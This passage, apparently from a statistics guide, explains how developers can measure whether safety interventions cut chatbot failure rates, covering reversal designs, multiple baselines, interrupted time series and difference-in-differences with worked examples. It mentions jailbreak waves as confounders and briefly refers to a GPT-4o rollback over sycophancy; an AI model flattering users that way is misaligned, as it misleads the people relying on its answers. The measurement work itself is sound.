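Many things could lower a failure rate in the week an intervention starts, but few would also raise it when the developer withdraws the intervention and lower it again when the developer restores it. Steady drift, for example, can't produce this pattern because it moves the rate in only one direction.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example has a baseline failure rate that starts at 20 per 100,000 conversations and falls by 5% a week. The intervention truly cuts failures by 25%, and each phase lasts two weeks.

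| | A (weeks 1–2) | B (weeks 3–4) | A (weeks 5–6) | B (weeks 7–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.5 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Observed rate | 19.5 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 10.8 |

The first two phases alone suggest a 32% reduction, because 13.2 / 19.5 is 0.68. To remove the drift, the developer compares the first B phase with the geometric mean of the A phases on either side, which is the square root of their product:

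estimated effect ratio = B1 / √(A1 × A2) = 13.2 / √(19.5 × 15.9) = 0.75

This works because the baseline falls by the same factor from each phase to the next, so the geometric mean of the two A phases equals the unobserved baseline during the B phase between them. The developer can make a second estimate by comparing the geometric mean of the two B phases with the A phase between them, which also gives 0.75. Comparing the average of the A phases with the average of the B phases would again give a 32% cut, because the baseline falls between each A phase and the B phase that follows it.

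With 10 million conversations in each phase, the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate is a 20% to 30% cut. The interval does not account for uneven drift, which can make an intervention that does nothing look clearly effective.

| Situation | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline, true 25% cut | 19.5 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 25% cut | 25% cut |
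| Misuse wave in A2, no true effect | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 18% cut | 33% cut |
| Four-week cycle, no true effect | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 25% cut | 25% cut |

The second row has two warning signs. The two estimates disagree, and the failure rate did not fall when the intervention first started. The third row has neither sign, but its pattern could occur if the developer updates a list of blocked jailbreaks every four weeks and people need two weeks to get around each update. If the updates coincide with the start of the B phases, failures will fall when each B phase starts and rise when it ends.

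### Standards for single-case designs

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, sets criteria for these designs in Version 5.0 of its handbook. This is the current version, and its *Study Review Protocol* (2025) still applies it to single-case studies. A study needs at least three opportunities to show an effect, at three different times, so an ABAB design is the shortest reversal design that qualifies. The researcher must decide when each phase starts and publish the individual measurements, not just the average for each phase.

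| Requirement | Highest rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | At least two A and two B | At least two A and two B |
| Measurements in first A phase | 6 | 3 |
| Measurements in each later phase | 5 | 3 |
| Little improvement during first A phase | Required | Not required |
| Outcome returns towards its first level in later A phases | Required | Not required |

For the last two requirements, reviewers compare every earlier measurement with every later one and calculate the share of pairs in which the later one is better. The trend check compares the last three measurements in the first A phase with those before them, and the reversibility check compares the first A phase with later A phases. The share must be at most 0.85 in both checks, a limit the handbook calls "relatively arbitrary and novel."

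The running example has 14 daily measurements per phase, which is more than enough. It would usually pass the trend check, with a share of about 0.6, because a 5% weekly decline is small compared with the daily variation. But it would usually fail the reversibility check, with a share of about 0.94, because the baseline has fallen by almost a fifth by the second A phase. It would therefore get the second rating, even though the geometric mean gives the right answer. These checks detect drift but do not correct for it.

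Two of the handbook's other rules don't suit rare failures. The handbook accepts a phase with three measurements as long enough if all three are identical. But if a severe failure occurs twice a week on average, any three days have a 42% chance of containing none, so three daily counts of zero are weak evidence of a lower rate. The handbook also accepts 80% agreement between observers, but two graders who never flag anything would agree on every conversation and miss every failure.

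### Choosing the switch dates at random

Behaviour analysts have traditionally waited for measurements to settle before introducing or withdrawing a treatment, which the textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* calls the steady state strategy. Waiting makes a change easier to see, but a drifting failure rate may never settle. The researcher might also switch at a moment that happens to favour the treatment. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, recommends choosing the switch dates at random to remove this source of bias.

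Choosing the switch dates at random also allows a randomisation test like the one for switchbacks. If the study lasts 56 days and each phase must last at least 10, there are 969 possible sets of three switch dates, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.1%. The test remains valid even if the baseline follows a four-week cycle. It can't be used if every phase is set in advance to last two weeks, because then only one schedule is possible.

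Ordinary significance tests are a poor substitute. Levin warns that successive measurements of one case tend to be similar, so tests that assume independence produce too many false positives. The 20% to 30% interval in the running example has the same weakness.

### N-of-1 trials

Doctors use a similar design, the *N-of-1 trial*, to find out whether a treatment works for one patient. The patient typically takes the treatment and a placebo in alternating periods, in random order, without knowing which is which. The method suits stable, long-term conditions and drugs whose effects start and stop quickly.

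A British trial called SAMSON, published in 2020, shows why the placebo matters. It combined N-of-1 trials of 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. Over 12 months, they took statins in four months, placebo in four and no tablets in four, in random order. Their symptom scores averaged about 16 out of 100 with statins, 15 with placebo and 8 without tablets. In a reversal design without a placebo, symptoms would have come and gone with the statins, and the drug would have seemed to cause an effect that came mostly from taking a tablet.

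The same mistake is possible with a chatbot. If a new filter comes with a notice that the company is monitoring conversations, the notice may deter misuse even if the filter catches nothing. The developer can check for this by keeping the notice during the A phases.

Levin considers N-of-1 trials less rigorous than many designs from behaviour analysis, although randomising the order of treatments and using a placebo address two of the main sources of bias. Another common worry is that one patient's result may not apply to others. This matters less to a developer studying one particular system, but the system and its users may still change after the trial.

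### When failures do not come back

A reversal design works only if withdrawing the intervention undoes its effect. Baer and colleagues recognised that successful treatments often don't meet this condition, because other people sustain the improved behaviour by rewarding it. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* gives the example of a shy child who gets treats for playing with other children. She makes friends and keeps playing with them after the treats stop.

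A chatbot's users can change in lasting ways too. They may have learned to phrase requests more clearly or stopped asking for things the chatbot refused. People who wanted to misuse it may have moved to another company's product and have no reason to check whether the filter is still on. Discarding the first few days after each switch, as in a switchback, removes only short-lived carryover.

If the baseline is flat at 20 per 100,000, the intervention lowers the rate to 15, and half of the improvement persists after the withdrawal, the four phases are 20, 15, 17.5 and 15, and the two estimates are cuts of 20% and 14% instead of 25%. If all of the improvement persists, the phases are 20, 15, 15 and 15. The developer cannot then tell a lasting effect from no effect from these rates alone, because they would be the same if the intervention had done nothing and a group of misusers had left for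 unrelated reasons on the day it started.

When the intervention is retraining, the developer can usually withdraw it by redeploying the old model. But if later updates were built on the new model, the old one will lack those updates as well as the intervention, so the comparison will measure their combined effect.

### Staggering the start instead

Baer and colleagues proposed the *multiple-baseline design* for changes that are irreversible or that nobody would want to reverse. The researcher tracks several behaviours, people or settings and introduces the treatment to one at a time. If each improves only when its own treatment starts, each additional improvement makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

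For a developer, the rows could be different products. In this example, all three baseline failure rates fall by 5% a week, and the intervention cuts failures by 25% in each product. Bold figures are failure rates per 100,000 with the intervention in place.

| Product | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 19.5 | **13.2** | **11.9** | **10.8** |
| Coding agent | 39.0 | 35.2 | **23.8** | **21.5** |
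| Search assistant | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.5 | **6.5** |

When the chatbot gets the intervention, its failure rate falls by 32%, while the two untreated products' rates fall by 10%. Dividing 0.68 by 0.90 gives the true effect ratio of 0.75. The result is the same when the coding agent gets the intervention, with the search assistant as the only untreated product. When the search assistant gets it last, no untreated product remains for comparison.

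The What Works Clearinghouse requires at least three rows with three different start dates. Every row must have measurements before the first start, and rows still waiting must have measurements when another row starts. This resembles the stepped-wedge design for organisations, but with very few rows. If the developer randomises only the order of three products, there are six possible orders, so a p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Randomising the start date within each row would allow more possible schedules.

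The rows can also be types of failure in one product, such as self-harm, fraud and harassment, if the developer can extend the intervention to one type at a time. But new instructions about self-harm may make a model more careful about harassment too. The harassment rate would then fall before the intervention covered harassment, and the developer might mistake the effect for drift. Using separate products avoids this, but their users may differ so much that a jailbreak affects one product and not the others.

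### Is it right to remove a safeguard that seems to work?

In an A/B test, the developer can justify withholding the intervention from some users by arguing that nobody yet knows whether it helps. That argument is weaker after a B phase in which failures fell by a third. In the running example, withdrawing the intervention for two weeks would allow about 400 additional failures, and some users may have come to rely on the protection.

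Baer and colleagues noted that schools and families may refuse repeated reversals because they seem harmful, but that refusing prevents anyone from finding out whether they are. Refusing is sensible when the failures involve self-harm or weapons. In other cases, the developer should ask whether the result could change a decision. If the filter is cheap and has no side effects, learning that it cuts failures by 25% rather than 32% isn't worth 400 failures. If it also blocks many legitimate requests, the developer may need to know whether it works at all, because keeping a useless filter for years also does harm.

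There are also ways to learn something without a full withdrawal:

- **Withdraw it for a small random group.** Removing the intervention from 5% of users for two weeks would allow about 20 extra failures instead of 400. As with a holdout, the estimate does not depend on steady drift. The 95% interval for the effect ratio would run from about 0.60 to 0.94.
- **Lower its strength.** If a looser filter threshold reduces the cut from 25% to 15%, two weeks at that setting would allow about 160 extra failures. The developer learns the difference between two settings, not the effect of having no filter. A related method is the changing criterion design, which Hartmann and Hall, in *The Changing Criterion Design*, illustrate with two case studies. It moves the target for a behaviour in steps, and the researcher checks whether the behaviour follows.
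- **Withdraw it for mild failures only.** The developer might stop filtering dismissive replies but keep filtering self-harm instructions. The result may not apply to the severe failures, for the same reasons that make milder failures an unreliable proxy in an A/B test.

The random group is usually the best choice, unless people can easily move to the unprotected accounts.

### Emergency rollbacks and pauses

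Companies sometimes withdraw a change because failures have suddenly risen. The record then looks like an ABA study in which B is the faulty version, but the company made the second switch at a peak, when the failure rate was likely to fall anyway. Behaviour analysts who wait for steady measurements also use the data to decide when to switch, but they don't switch at a peak.

Suppose a chatbot's baseline is 20 failures per 100,000. A jailbreak adds another 20 in its worst week, and this excess then halves every week. Staff wrongly suspect a recent update and roll it back at the end of the worst week. Over the next three weeks, the rate falls from 40 to 30, 25 and 22.5, so the rollback appears to have cut failures by 44%.

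When and where failures fall can provide better evidence. A jailbreak usually fades over days or weeks, while removing a faulty version should work within hours. If the rollback reaches three regions on different days and failures drop sharply in each region on the day it arrives, the update probably caused them. Other emergency measures often obscure this evidence. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the day before it began its rollback in April 2025, so a fall in sycophancy that week could not have shown how much each change contributed.

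Pausing access to a model provides even less evidence about its failure rate. While OpenAI's long-horizon model was paused, it had no failures in use, but it also had no opportunities to fail, so there was no rate to calculate. The model returned with new safeguards, so the periods on either side of the pause allow only an ordinary before-and-after comparison. A pause can still reveal displacement. If harmful requests to a company's other models rise as soon as one model becomes unavailable and fall when it returns, some people are probably switching between them.

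## Estimating the effect from a single time series

If an intervention reached everyone on one date and the developer can't withdraw it, the developer can no longer measure the baseline directly. In an *interrupted time series* analysis, the developer fits a trend to the failure rates from before the launch, projects it past the launch date to estimate the baseline, and compares that estimate with the observed rates. This assumes that the baseline kept following its earlier trend, rather than staying flat as a before-and-after comparison assumes. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) ranks interrupted time series among the most effective designs available without random assignment.

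### Segmented regression

The usual model for failure counts is

log E[Y] = log N + b0 + b1 t + b2 D + b3 (t − T) D

Y is the number of failures in week t, E[Y] is its expected value, N is the number of conversations that week, and T is the week of the launch. D is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. The term log N, called an *offset*, makes expected failures double when traffic doubles. Without it, growth in traffic would look like drift.

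The next table gives simulated failure counts for the running example of 5 million conversations a week. The baseline failure rate starts at 20 per 100,000 conversations and falls by 5% a week. An intervention launched at the start of week 13 cuts failures by 25%. The weekly counts have three times the variance they would have if failures were independent.

| Weeks | Failures in each week |
|---|---|
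| 1–6 | 978, 998, 965, 802, 829, 803 |
| 7–12 | 665, 708, 632, 665, 586, 532 |
| 13–18, with the intervention | 430, 365, 326, 364, 374, 307 |
| 19–24, with the intervention | 271, 286, 297, 219, 254, 246 |

The average falls from 15.3 to 6.2 per 100,000, so a before-and-after comparison gives a 59% cut. The regression gives a much better answer.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | In ordinary terms |
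|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Log of the baseline rate at t = 0, just before the series begins | −8.44 | 21.5 per 100,000 |
| b1 | Weekly change in the log of the baseline | −0.056 | Baseline falls 5.4% a week |
| b2 | Change in level at the launch | −0.257 | 23% cut in week 13 |
| b3 | Weekly change in the effect after the launch | +0.006 | Effect ratio rises 0.6% a week |

The estimated effect ratio in any week after the launch is e^(b2 + b3(t − T)). The estimate rises from 0.77 in week 13 to 0.82 in week 24, although the true ratio is 0.75 throughout. The week 24 estimate is less certain because the projection extends further from the data. Its 95% interval is 0.68 to 1.01, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 in week 13.

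Subtracting T in the last term makes b2 measure the change at the launch. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely used tutorial, originally multiplied D by t instead of t − T. Lopez Bernal and colleagues fixed the equation in a *Corrigendum* (2020) because readers could misinterpret the coefficients. In the original version, b2 is the gap between the two trend lines extended back to week 0. On the simulated counts it would be −0.334, which a reader could easily mistake for a 28% cut at the launch.

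The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. The regression uses 36 months of hospital data from before the ban and 23 from after, and estimates an 11% fall in admissions for acute coronary events.

### Choices to make before looking at the result

The developer first decides whether to expect a change in level, a change in slope or both. An output filter should lower the failure rate at once, so the developer can model only a level change and drop the b3 term. An intervention that users adapt to over months needs the slope term. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing between these models based on the data, because trying several makes it more likely that one will show an effect that is only chance variation. On the simulated counts, the model with only a level change gives an estimated cut of 22%.

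There is no agreed minimum number of points. *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable* (Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) required six on each side, while *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) recommends twelve. The number a developer needs depends on the size of the effect and how much the counts vary. The table shows the smallest cut the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting if counts typically vary by 7% around their trend and the weeks are independent.

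| Weeks on each side | Level change only | Average effect, with slope change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 26% |
| 12 | 15% | 19% |
| 26 | 10% | 13% |
| 52 | 7% | 10% |

Allowing for a trend makes the estimated level change less precise, because the developer has to estimate the slope as well. With 12 weeks on each side, the variance is about four times that of a plain before-and-after comparison. A longer history helps only if the old trend still applies, and data from before a major model release may describe a different system.

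Daily counts provide seven times as many data points as weekly counts, but the gain in information is smaller because a jailbreak or a news story tends to affect several days in a row. A model of daily counts also needs a term for each day of the week. The main advantage of daily counts is that they show whether the failure rate changed on the day of the launch or three days earlier. Weekly counts are easier to model for severe failures that occur only a few times a week.

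Yearly cycles are a harder problem. If many of a chatbot's users are students, an intervention launched in late June coincides with the end of term. A developer with several years of data can add a term for each calendar month or a pair of sine and cosine curves to the model. No model can separate the effect of the summer from the effect of the intervention with only six months of data.

If the launch was gradual, the developer leaves out the weeks when only some users had the intervention but still counts those weeks in t. People may also react to an announced change before it happens. *Impact of pharmaceutical policy interventions on utilization of antipsychotic medicines in Finland and Portugal* therefore leaves out the four months before each new policy, and reports similar results with those months included.

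### Overdispersion and autocorrelation

A standard Poisson regression assumes that the variance of each count equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more, which is called *overdispersion*. To measure it, the developer squares the difference between each observed and fitted count, divides by the fitted count, adds up these values, and divides the total by the number of points minus the number of coefficients. If the assumption holds, the result should be about 1. For the simulated counts, it is 2.4 when the model includes only a level change.

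The simplest remedy, quasi-Poisson regression, keeps the estimates and multiplies the standard errors by the square root of this number, which is 1.5 here. The interval for the 22% cut widens from 16%–27% to 13%–30%. Both include the true 25%. Negative binomial regression instead includes the extra variance in the model.

High traffic makes overdispersion worse. If shared causes such as news stories move the failure rate by 10% from week to week, the ratio of variance to mean is about 2 with 100 failures a week and 11 with 1,000. In an analysis of monthly malaria cases in Côte d'Ivoire, *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?* found a ratio of about 118, so the uncorrected standard errors were roughly a tenth of the right size.

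*Autocorrelation* means that neighbouring points resemble each other even after the model has accounted for the trend. A jailbreak that raises failures this week will probably still raise them next week. Suppose each week's deviation from the trend has a correlation of ρ with the previous week's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further week. The variance of the mean of a long series is then larger than for independent weeks by a factor of

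(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error grows by a factor of 1.7. A 95% interval that ignores this would contain the true mean only about 74% of the time. Twelve correlated weeks give about as much information as four or five independent ones. Baicker and Svoronos cite a review of 220 drug studies, a third of which did not try to account for autocorrelation.

The developer can check for it by plotting the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values, and correlating each with the one before. With 24 weeks of data, this correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the weeks are independent. The remedies fall into three groups:

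- **Explain the correlation.** Lopez Bernal and colleagues find that in health data, terms for the season often remove most of it. For a chatbot, the developer might add the weekly number of requests that use a known jailbreak, provided that the intervention could not have changed it.
- **Widen the standard errors.** Newey-West standard errors keep the original estimates but allow for correlation between nearby residuals.
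- **Model the correlation.** Prais-Winsten regression and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimate ρ along with the trend. ARIMA models can describe more complicated patterns, but Baicker and Svoronos put their requirement at 100 points or more.

None of these works perfectly for a short series. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series studies* compared several methods on simulated continuous data. All of them gave the right effect on average, but their 95% intervals generally contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. REML usually did best, but with fewer than 12 points in total, ordinary regression with no correction for autocorrelation had better coverage, even when the autocorrelation was strong, because so few points give a poor estimate of ρ.

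### Threats and how to check for them

If the projected baseline is wrong, the estimated effect will be wrong too, even with correct standard errors. The coefficient b2 includes the effect of everything that changed at the launch, such as a co-intervention or a new grader. Regrading transcripts from both periods with the same grader removes the effect of the grader change, and a comparison series can reveal some co-interventions.

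Launching an intervention in response to a spike in failures biases the estimate more here than in a before-and-after comparison. Both methods are subject to regression to the mean, but here the spike also steepens the trend that the developer projects forward. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 failures a week for eight weeks, then 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 as a jailbreak spreads. The developer launches a useless filter, the jailbreak dies out at once, and failures return to 1,000. A before-and-after comparison shows an 8% cut. The fitted trend rises by about 3% a week, and projecting it over the next 12 weeks gives an apparent cut of 35%. Leaving the spike weeks out of the fit helps if the developer can tell when the spike began.

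Even without a spike, the baseline may have been about to change direction. The developer can project several plausible *trend shapes* and see how much the estimated effect depends on the choice. The next table compares projections from each shape, fitted to the simulated counts before the launch, with the total number of failures in weeks 13–24.

| Assumed baseline | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
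| No trend | 59% cut |
| Constant percentage fall, fitted to weeks 1–12 | 20% cut |
| Constant percentage fall, fitted to weeks 7–12 | 27% cut |
| Same number fewer failures each week, fitted to weeks 1–12 | 21% rise |

The last row has the wrong sign because a straight line through the early counts would reach zero shortly after week 24. The first 12 weeks give almost no reason to prefer the percentage trend, since both trends typically miss the weekly counts by about 40 failures. The straight line is still implausible, because failure rates rarely fall steadily to zero. If two plausible trends imply opposite effects, the series can't show whether the intervention worked.

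*Placebo dates* test how often the method finds effects that do not exist. The developer pretends that the launch happened earlier and runs the same analysis on data from before the real launch. In the simulated series, a pretend launch in week 7 gives a 6% cut, with an interval from a 17% cut to a 7% rise. The interval includes zero, so this check shows no clear false effect. With a full year of earlier data, the developer could try 29 placebo dates with 12 weeks on each side. If five of them show an effect at least as large as the real one, an effect of that size is fairly common for this series. The 29 analyses share much of their data, so they are not independent tests. Placebo dates also can't reveal a co-intervention that happened only on the real launch date.

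A change log helps with that if staff write it before anyone knows the result. Each entry should give the date of a change, which users it reached and whether it could raise or lower the failure rate. Someone who looks for explanations afterwards will probably search harder if the intervention seems to have failed, and may easily dismiss inconvenient events if it seems to have worked.

### Comparisons with randomised trials

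Researchers have tested the method on randomised trials by analysing the treated group alone as a time series, then comparing the result with the trial's own estimate. Fretheim and colleagues did this for eight health care trials, which gave nine comparisons. In eight of the nine, the 95% intervals of the two estimates overlapped.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard of agreement, because two estimates can meet it and still have opposite signs. In a British trial of specialist chest pain units, the estimated effect on hospital admissions was a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the trial analysis (interval −2.7 to 5.8) and a fall of 5.2 points in the time series (interval −9.0 to −1.3). Fretheim and colleagues count this as agreement. They also point out that the trial analysis missed a difference in trends before the units opened, when admissions were rising slightly in the treated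 hospitals and falling slightly in the others. Only four of the eight trials had at least six data points both before and after the intervention, and several of the other comparisons had intervals too wide to be informative.

The one clear disagreement came from a trial of educational messages sent to doctors treating diabetes. The share of patients who met a blood sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. In a time series from the treated practices alone, the messages would have appeared to stop the decline. But the decline stopped at the same time in practices that received no messages, and the researchers never found out why.

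Baicker and Svoronos found a much worse failure in Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In the randomised comparison, winning the lottery raised emergency department visits by 0.10 per person over about 19 months. They then analysed the 9,612 winners alone, using data from 31 two-week periods before the lottery and 41 after.

| Method | Estimated effect on visits per person |
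|---|---|
| Randomised trial | +0.10 |
| Before-and-after comparison | +0.04 |
| Interrupted time series | −0.28 |
| Interrupted time series, with the sign-up period modelled separately | −0.07 |

Visits by future winners had risen steeply just before the lottery, probably because hospitals encouraged patients to sign up. The regression projected that rise into the following year and a half, so ordinary visit numbers looked like a large reduction. Controlling for flu or using each person's own notification date made little difference. Baicker and Svoronos conclude that agreement between several versions of the model is poor evidence that any of them is right. Searching for the sharpest break in the series was more useful, because the break came at the start of sign-up instead of at the lottery. They also found 11 significant breaks before the lottery, which suggests the series was too unstable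 to project.

Studies in education have had better results, but they used comparison schools as well as treated ones. St.Clair, Cook and Hallberg (2014), in *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, used six measurements from before the intervention and came extremely close to the results of one randomised experiment. They warn that adding earlier points can increase bias if the model gets the difference between the groups' trends wrong. St.Clair, Hallberg and Cook's *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2016) made three further comparisons and found no bias where the difference in trends was clear and easy to model, but mixed results where it was volatile. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combined 12 studies of this kind and found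 a very small average bias, between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. These studies don't show that a treated series would have done as well without a comparison group.

### Short trends and frequent releases

AI systems change much faster than the services tested in the health trials. The four ChatGPT models in Williams and colleagues' replay study lasted about two months each on average, and OpenAI adjusted their system prompts in between. A developer can add a level change to the regression for every release. But if the slope may also change at each release, only the weeks between the previous release and the next one help estimate the effect. With six weeks of data on either side of the launch, the intervention would have to cut failures by about a quarter to be detectable, even if nothing else happened on the launch date.

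An intervention may also change how the failure rate moves from week to week. For example, a filter that staff update daily might shorten waves of jailbreaks from weeks to days without changing the usual rate. In *Dynamic causal inference with time series data*, Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026) argue that segmented regression can be biased in such cases because it allows only for changes in level and slope. They propose a state-space model, in which the trend and the effect can both change over time. With a single treated series, the estimate still depends on that model being right, and a more flexible model needs more data.

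AI developers have some advantages over hospitals, because they know to the minute when a filter went live and can regrade old conversations. A single series can therefore be convincing when the effect is sudden and much larger than the usual weekly variation. OpenAI's 65% fall in October 2025 might have been convincing if the company had published weekly rates. The seven weeks between the August version and the October rollout are too few to estimate a slope well. But a 65% drop within days of the rollout would have been obvious, while a gradual decline since August would have suggested drift.

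## Adding a comparison series the intervention did not touch

In the trial of messages to diabetes doctors, only the data from practices that received no messages showed that the decline had stopped everywhere at once. For an AI system, a *comparison series* is a failure rate that the intervention could not have affected, recorded over the same period. It lets evaluators see the effect of shared drift after the launch instead of assuming it from a projected trend.

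### Candidates and how they go wrong

Nobody assigns the comparison group at random, so the developer has to find one that responds to the same disturbances as the treated group.

| Comparison series | Drift it is likely to share | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same product in another region | Model updates, jailbreaks that spread worldwide | Users reach the unprotected region through another account; holidays and news differ |
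| Another product built on the same model | Vendor changes, infrastructure faults | Blocked users move to it; its own team changes it |
| An older model version still in service | News, seasons, changes of grader | People who dislike the new version switch back; the remaining users become less typical |
| A failure type the intervention could not affect | New users, traffic mix, most faults | Retraining spreads to it; a jailbreak may raise only one type |

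Another failure type is often the best comparison series, because the same users and servers produce both series. If a filter blocks only self-harm instructions, the developer might compare their rate with the rate of invented legal citations. An influx of inexperienced users could raise both rates. Zhang and Esposito likewise compared interview tickets with technical-issue tickets. Even a narrow filter can contaminate the comparison, though. If it ends a conversation after blocking a reply, the user sends fewer messages that could produce a false citation.

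Contamination can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose an intervention truly cuts failures by 25%. If it also lowers the comparison rate by 10%, the developer divides 0.75 by 0.90 and finds a 17% cut. If blocked users instead move to the comparison product and raise its rate by 10%, the developer divides 0.75 by 1.10 and finds a 32% cut. Pre-launch data cannot reveal either problem, because the contamination starts with the intervention.

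### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to use a comparison series is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change. If T0 and T1 are the treated group's failure rates before and after the launch, and C0 and C1 are the comparison group's, then

estimated effect = (T1 − T0) − (C1 − C0)

This comparison relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the intervention the treated rate would have changed by the same amount as the comparison rate. The two groups can start with different failure rates, as long as the gap would have stayed constant. As in a switchback, the comparison also requires that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the intervention, an assumption that analysts often leave unstated (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*).

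"The same amount" can mean the same number of failures or the same percentage, and the choice changes the estimated effect. Suppose the treated rate falls from 40 to 24 per 100,000 conversations while the comparison rate falls from 20 to 14.

| Scale | Assumed drift | Estimated baseline after the launch | Failures removed per 100,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Both baselines fall by 6 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 10 | 29% |
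| Ratio | Both baselines fall by 30% | 40 × 0.7 = 28 | 4 | 14% |

More conversations would not make these answers agree. They agree only if the two groups start with the same failure rate or the comparison group's rate doesn't change. More generally, *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if assignment is as good as random, baselines are stable over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. In either of the first two cases, a developer could get the right answer from a single comparison, across groups in the first or across time in the second.

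The ratio scale is usually more plausible for failure rates, because a jailbreak or a change in the traffic mix tends to multiply them. An infrastructure fault that adds the same number of failures per 100,000 to every product would suit the additive scale. To work with ratios, the developer can fit a Poisson regression, as the online textbook chapter *Concerns in DID* suggests. With an offset for traffic, the model is

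log E[Y] = log N + a + b × G + c × P + d × G × P

Y is the number of failures and N is the number of conversations. G is 1 for the treated group, and P is 1 after the launch. The term c is the drift shared by both groups, and e^d is the effect ratio, which here is (24/40) / (14/20), or 0.86.

The comparison series adds noise. With 5 million conversations in each group and period, failures fall from 2,000 to 1,200 in the treated group and from 1,000 to 700 in the comparison group. If failures are independent, the 95% interval for the effect ratio runs from 0.76 to 0.97. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for the treated group's before-and-after ratio alone.

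Even this interval is too narrow, because each product has its own disturbances that don't average out over millions of conversations. If these disturbances typically move the ratio of the two products' rates by a further 10% between periods, the interval widens to 0.68–1.08, which includes 1, the value for an intervention with no effect. Roth and colleagues describe a standard correction that uses a t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom, where J is the number of separate groups. One treated product and one comparison leave zero degrees of freedom, so the correction can't be used, and the developer has to estimate the size of the disturbances from earlier periods or from other untreated products.

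### What earlier data can settle

Earlier periods can help the developer choose a scale if the baseline was already drifting. Suppose the comparison rate fell from 25 to 20 over the two months before the launch, a drop of 5 failures, or 20%. If the treated rate fell from 50 to 40 over the same period, it also dropped by 20%, which supports the ratio scale. If it fell from 45 to 40, it also dropped by 5 failures, which supports the additive scale.

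With 1 million conversations in each group and period, these two histories are less than one standard error apart, so the developer could easily pick the wrong one. With 5 million, they are about two standard errors apart. If both rates had been flat, the earlier data would fit both scales equally well.

Parallel trends are also more reassuring over a longer history, because the groups had more chances to drift apart. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, gives this reason for preferring more pre-treatment data. But a parallel past doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. In an example that Roth and colleagues repeat from other economists, boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13, when their heights diverge, but bar mitzvahs, which happen at that age, don't cause the divergence.

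Analysts commonly test whether the trends differed before the launch and proceed if the difference isn't significant. That test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Suppose an intervention does nothing, but the treated and comparison rates are steadily drifting apart. If the estimates before and after the launch are equally precise, and the test would detect the drift half the time, then the analysis will also show a false effect half the time, ten times the nominal 5%. Proceeding only when the difference isn't significant can add more bias, because it selects the cases in which random variation masked the drift.

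A better test requires the developer to show that the trends are similar. The developer first decides how large a difference in trends would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. A small sample then makes the design harder to justify, not easier.

Matching groups by their recent failure rates can also bias the comparison. Suppose a treated customer normally has 40 failures per 100,000 and most other customers have 20. If the developer chooses comparison customers who also had 40 last month, many of them will have had an unusually bad month and will soon return to 20. This regression to the mean in the comparison group would look like drift and hide a real effect of the intervention.

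### Bounds for imperfectly parallel trends

A developer who doubts that the trends were exactly parallel can calculate how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the departures from parallel trends seen before the launch to limit how large the departure after it could be. One version assumes that the later departure is at most M times the largest earlier one.

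Suppose the ratio of the treated rate to the comparison rate never changed by more than 5% between earlier periods. The table applies this limit to the estimated effect ratio of 0.86 and does not account for chance variation.

| M | Largest departure after the launch | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 14% cut |
| 1 | 5% | 10% to 18% cut |
| 2 | 10% | 6% to 22% cut |
| 3 | 16% | 1% to 26% cut |

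Once M reaches about 3.2, the range includes zero effect. This is the *breakdown value*, which Roth and colleagues recommend reporting as standard practice. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the earlier departures, so its intervals are wider. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) uses the expansion of Medicaid as a worked example and estimates a rise of 6.18 percentage points in insurance coverage, with a breakdown value between 1.5 and 2.

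Whether 3.2 is reassuring depends on what else happened near the launch. Without the intervention, a departure three times larger than any before is unlikely if no other team changed either product around then, but quite possible if a new jailbreak affected only one product that week.

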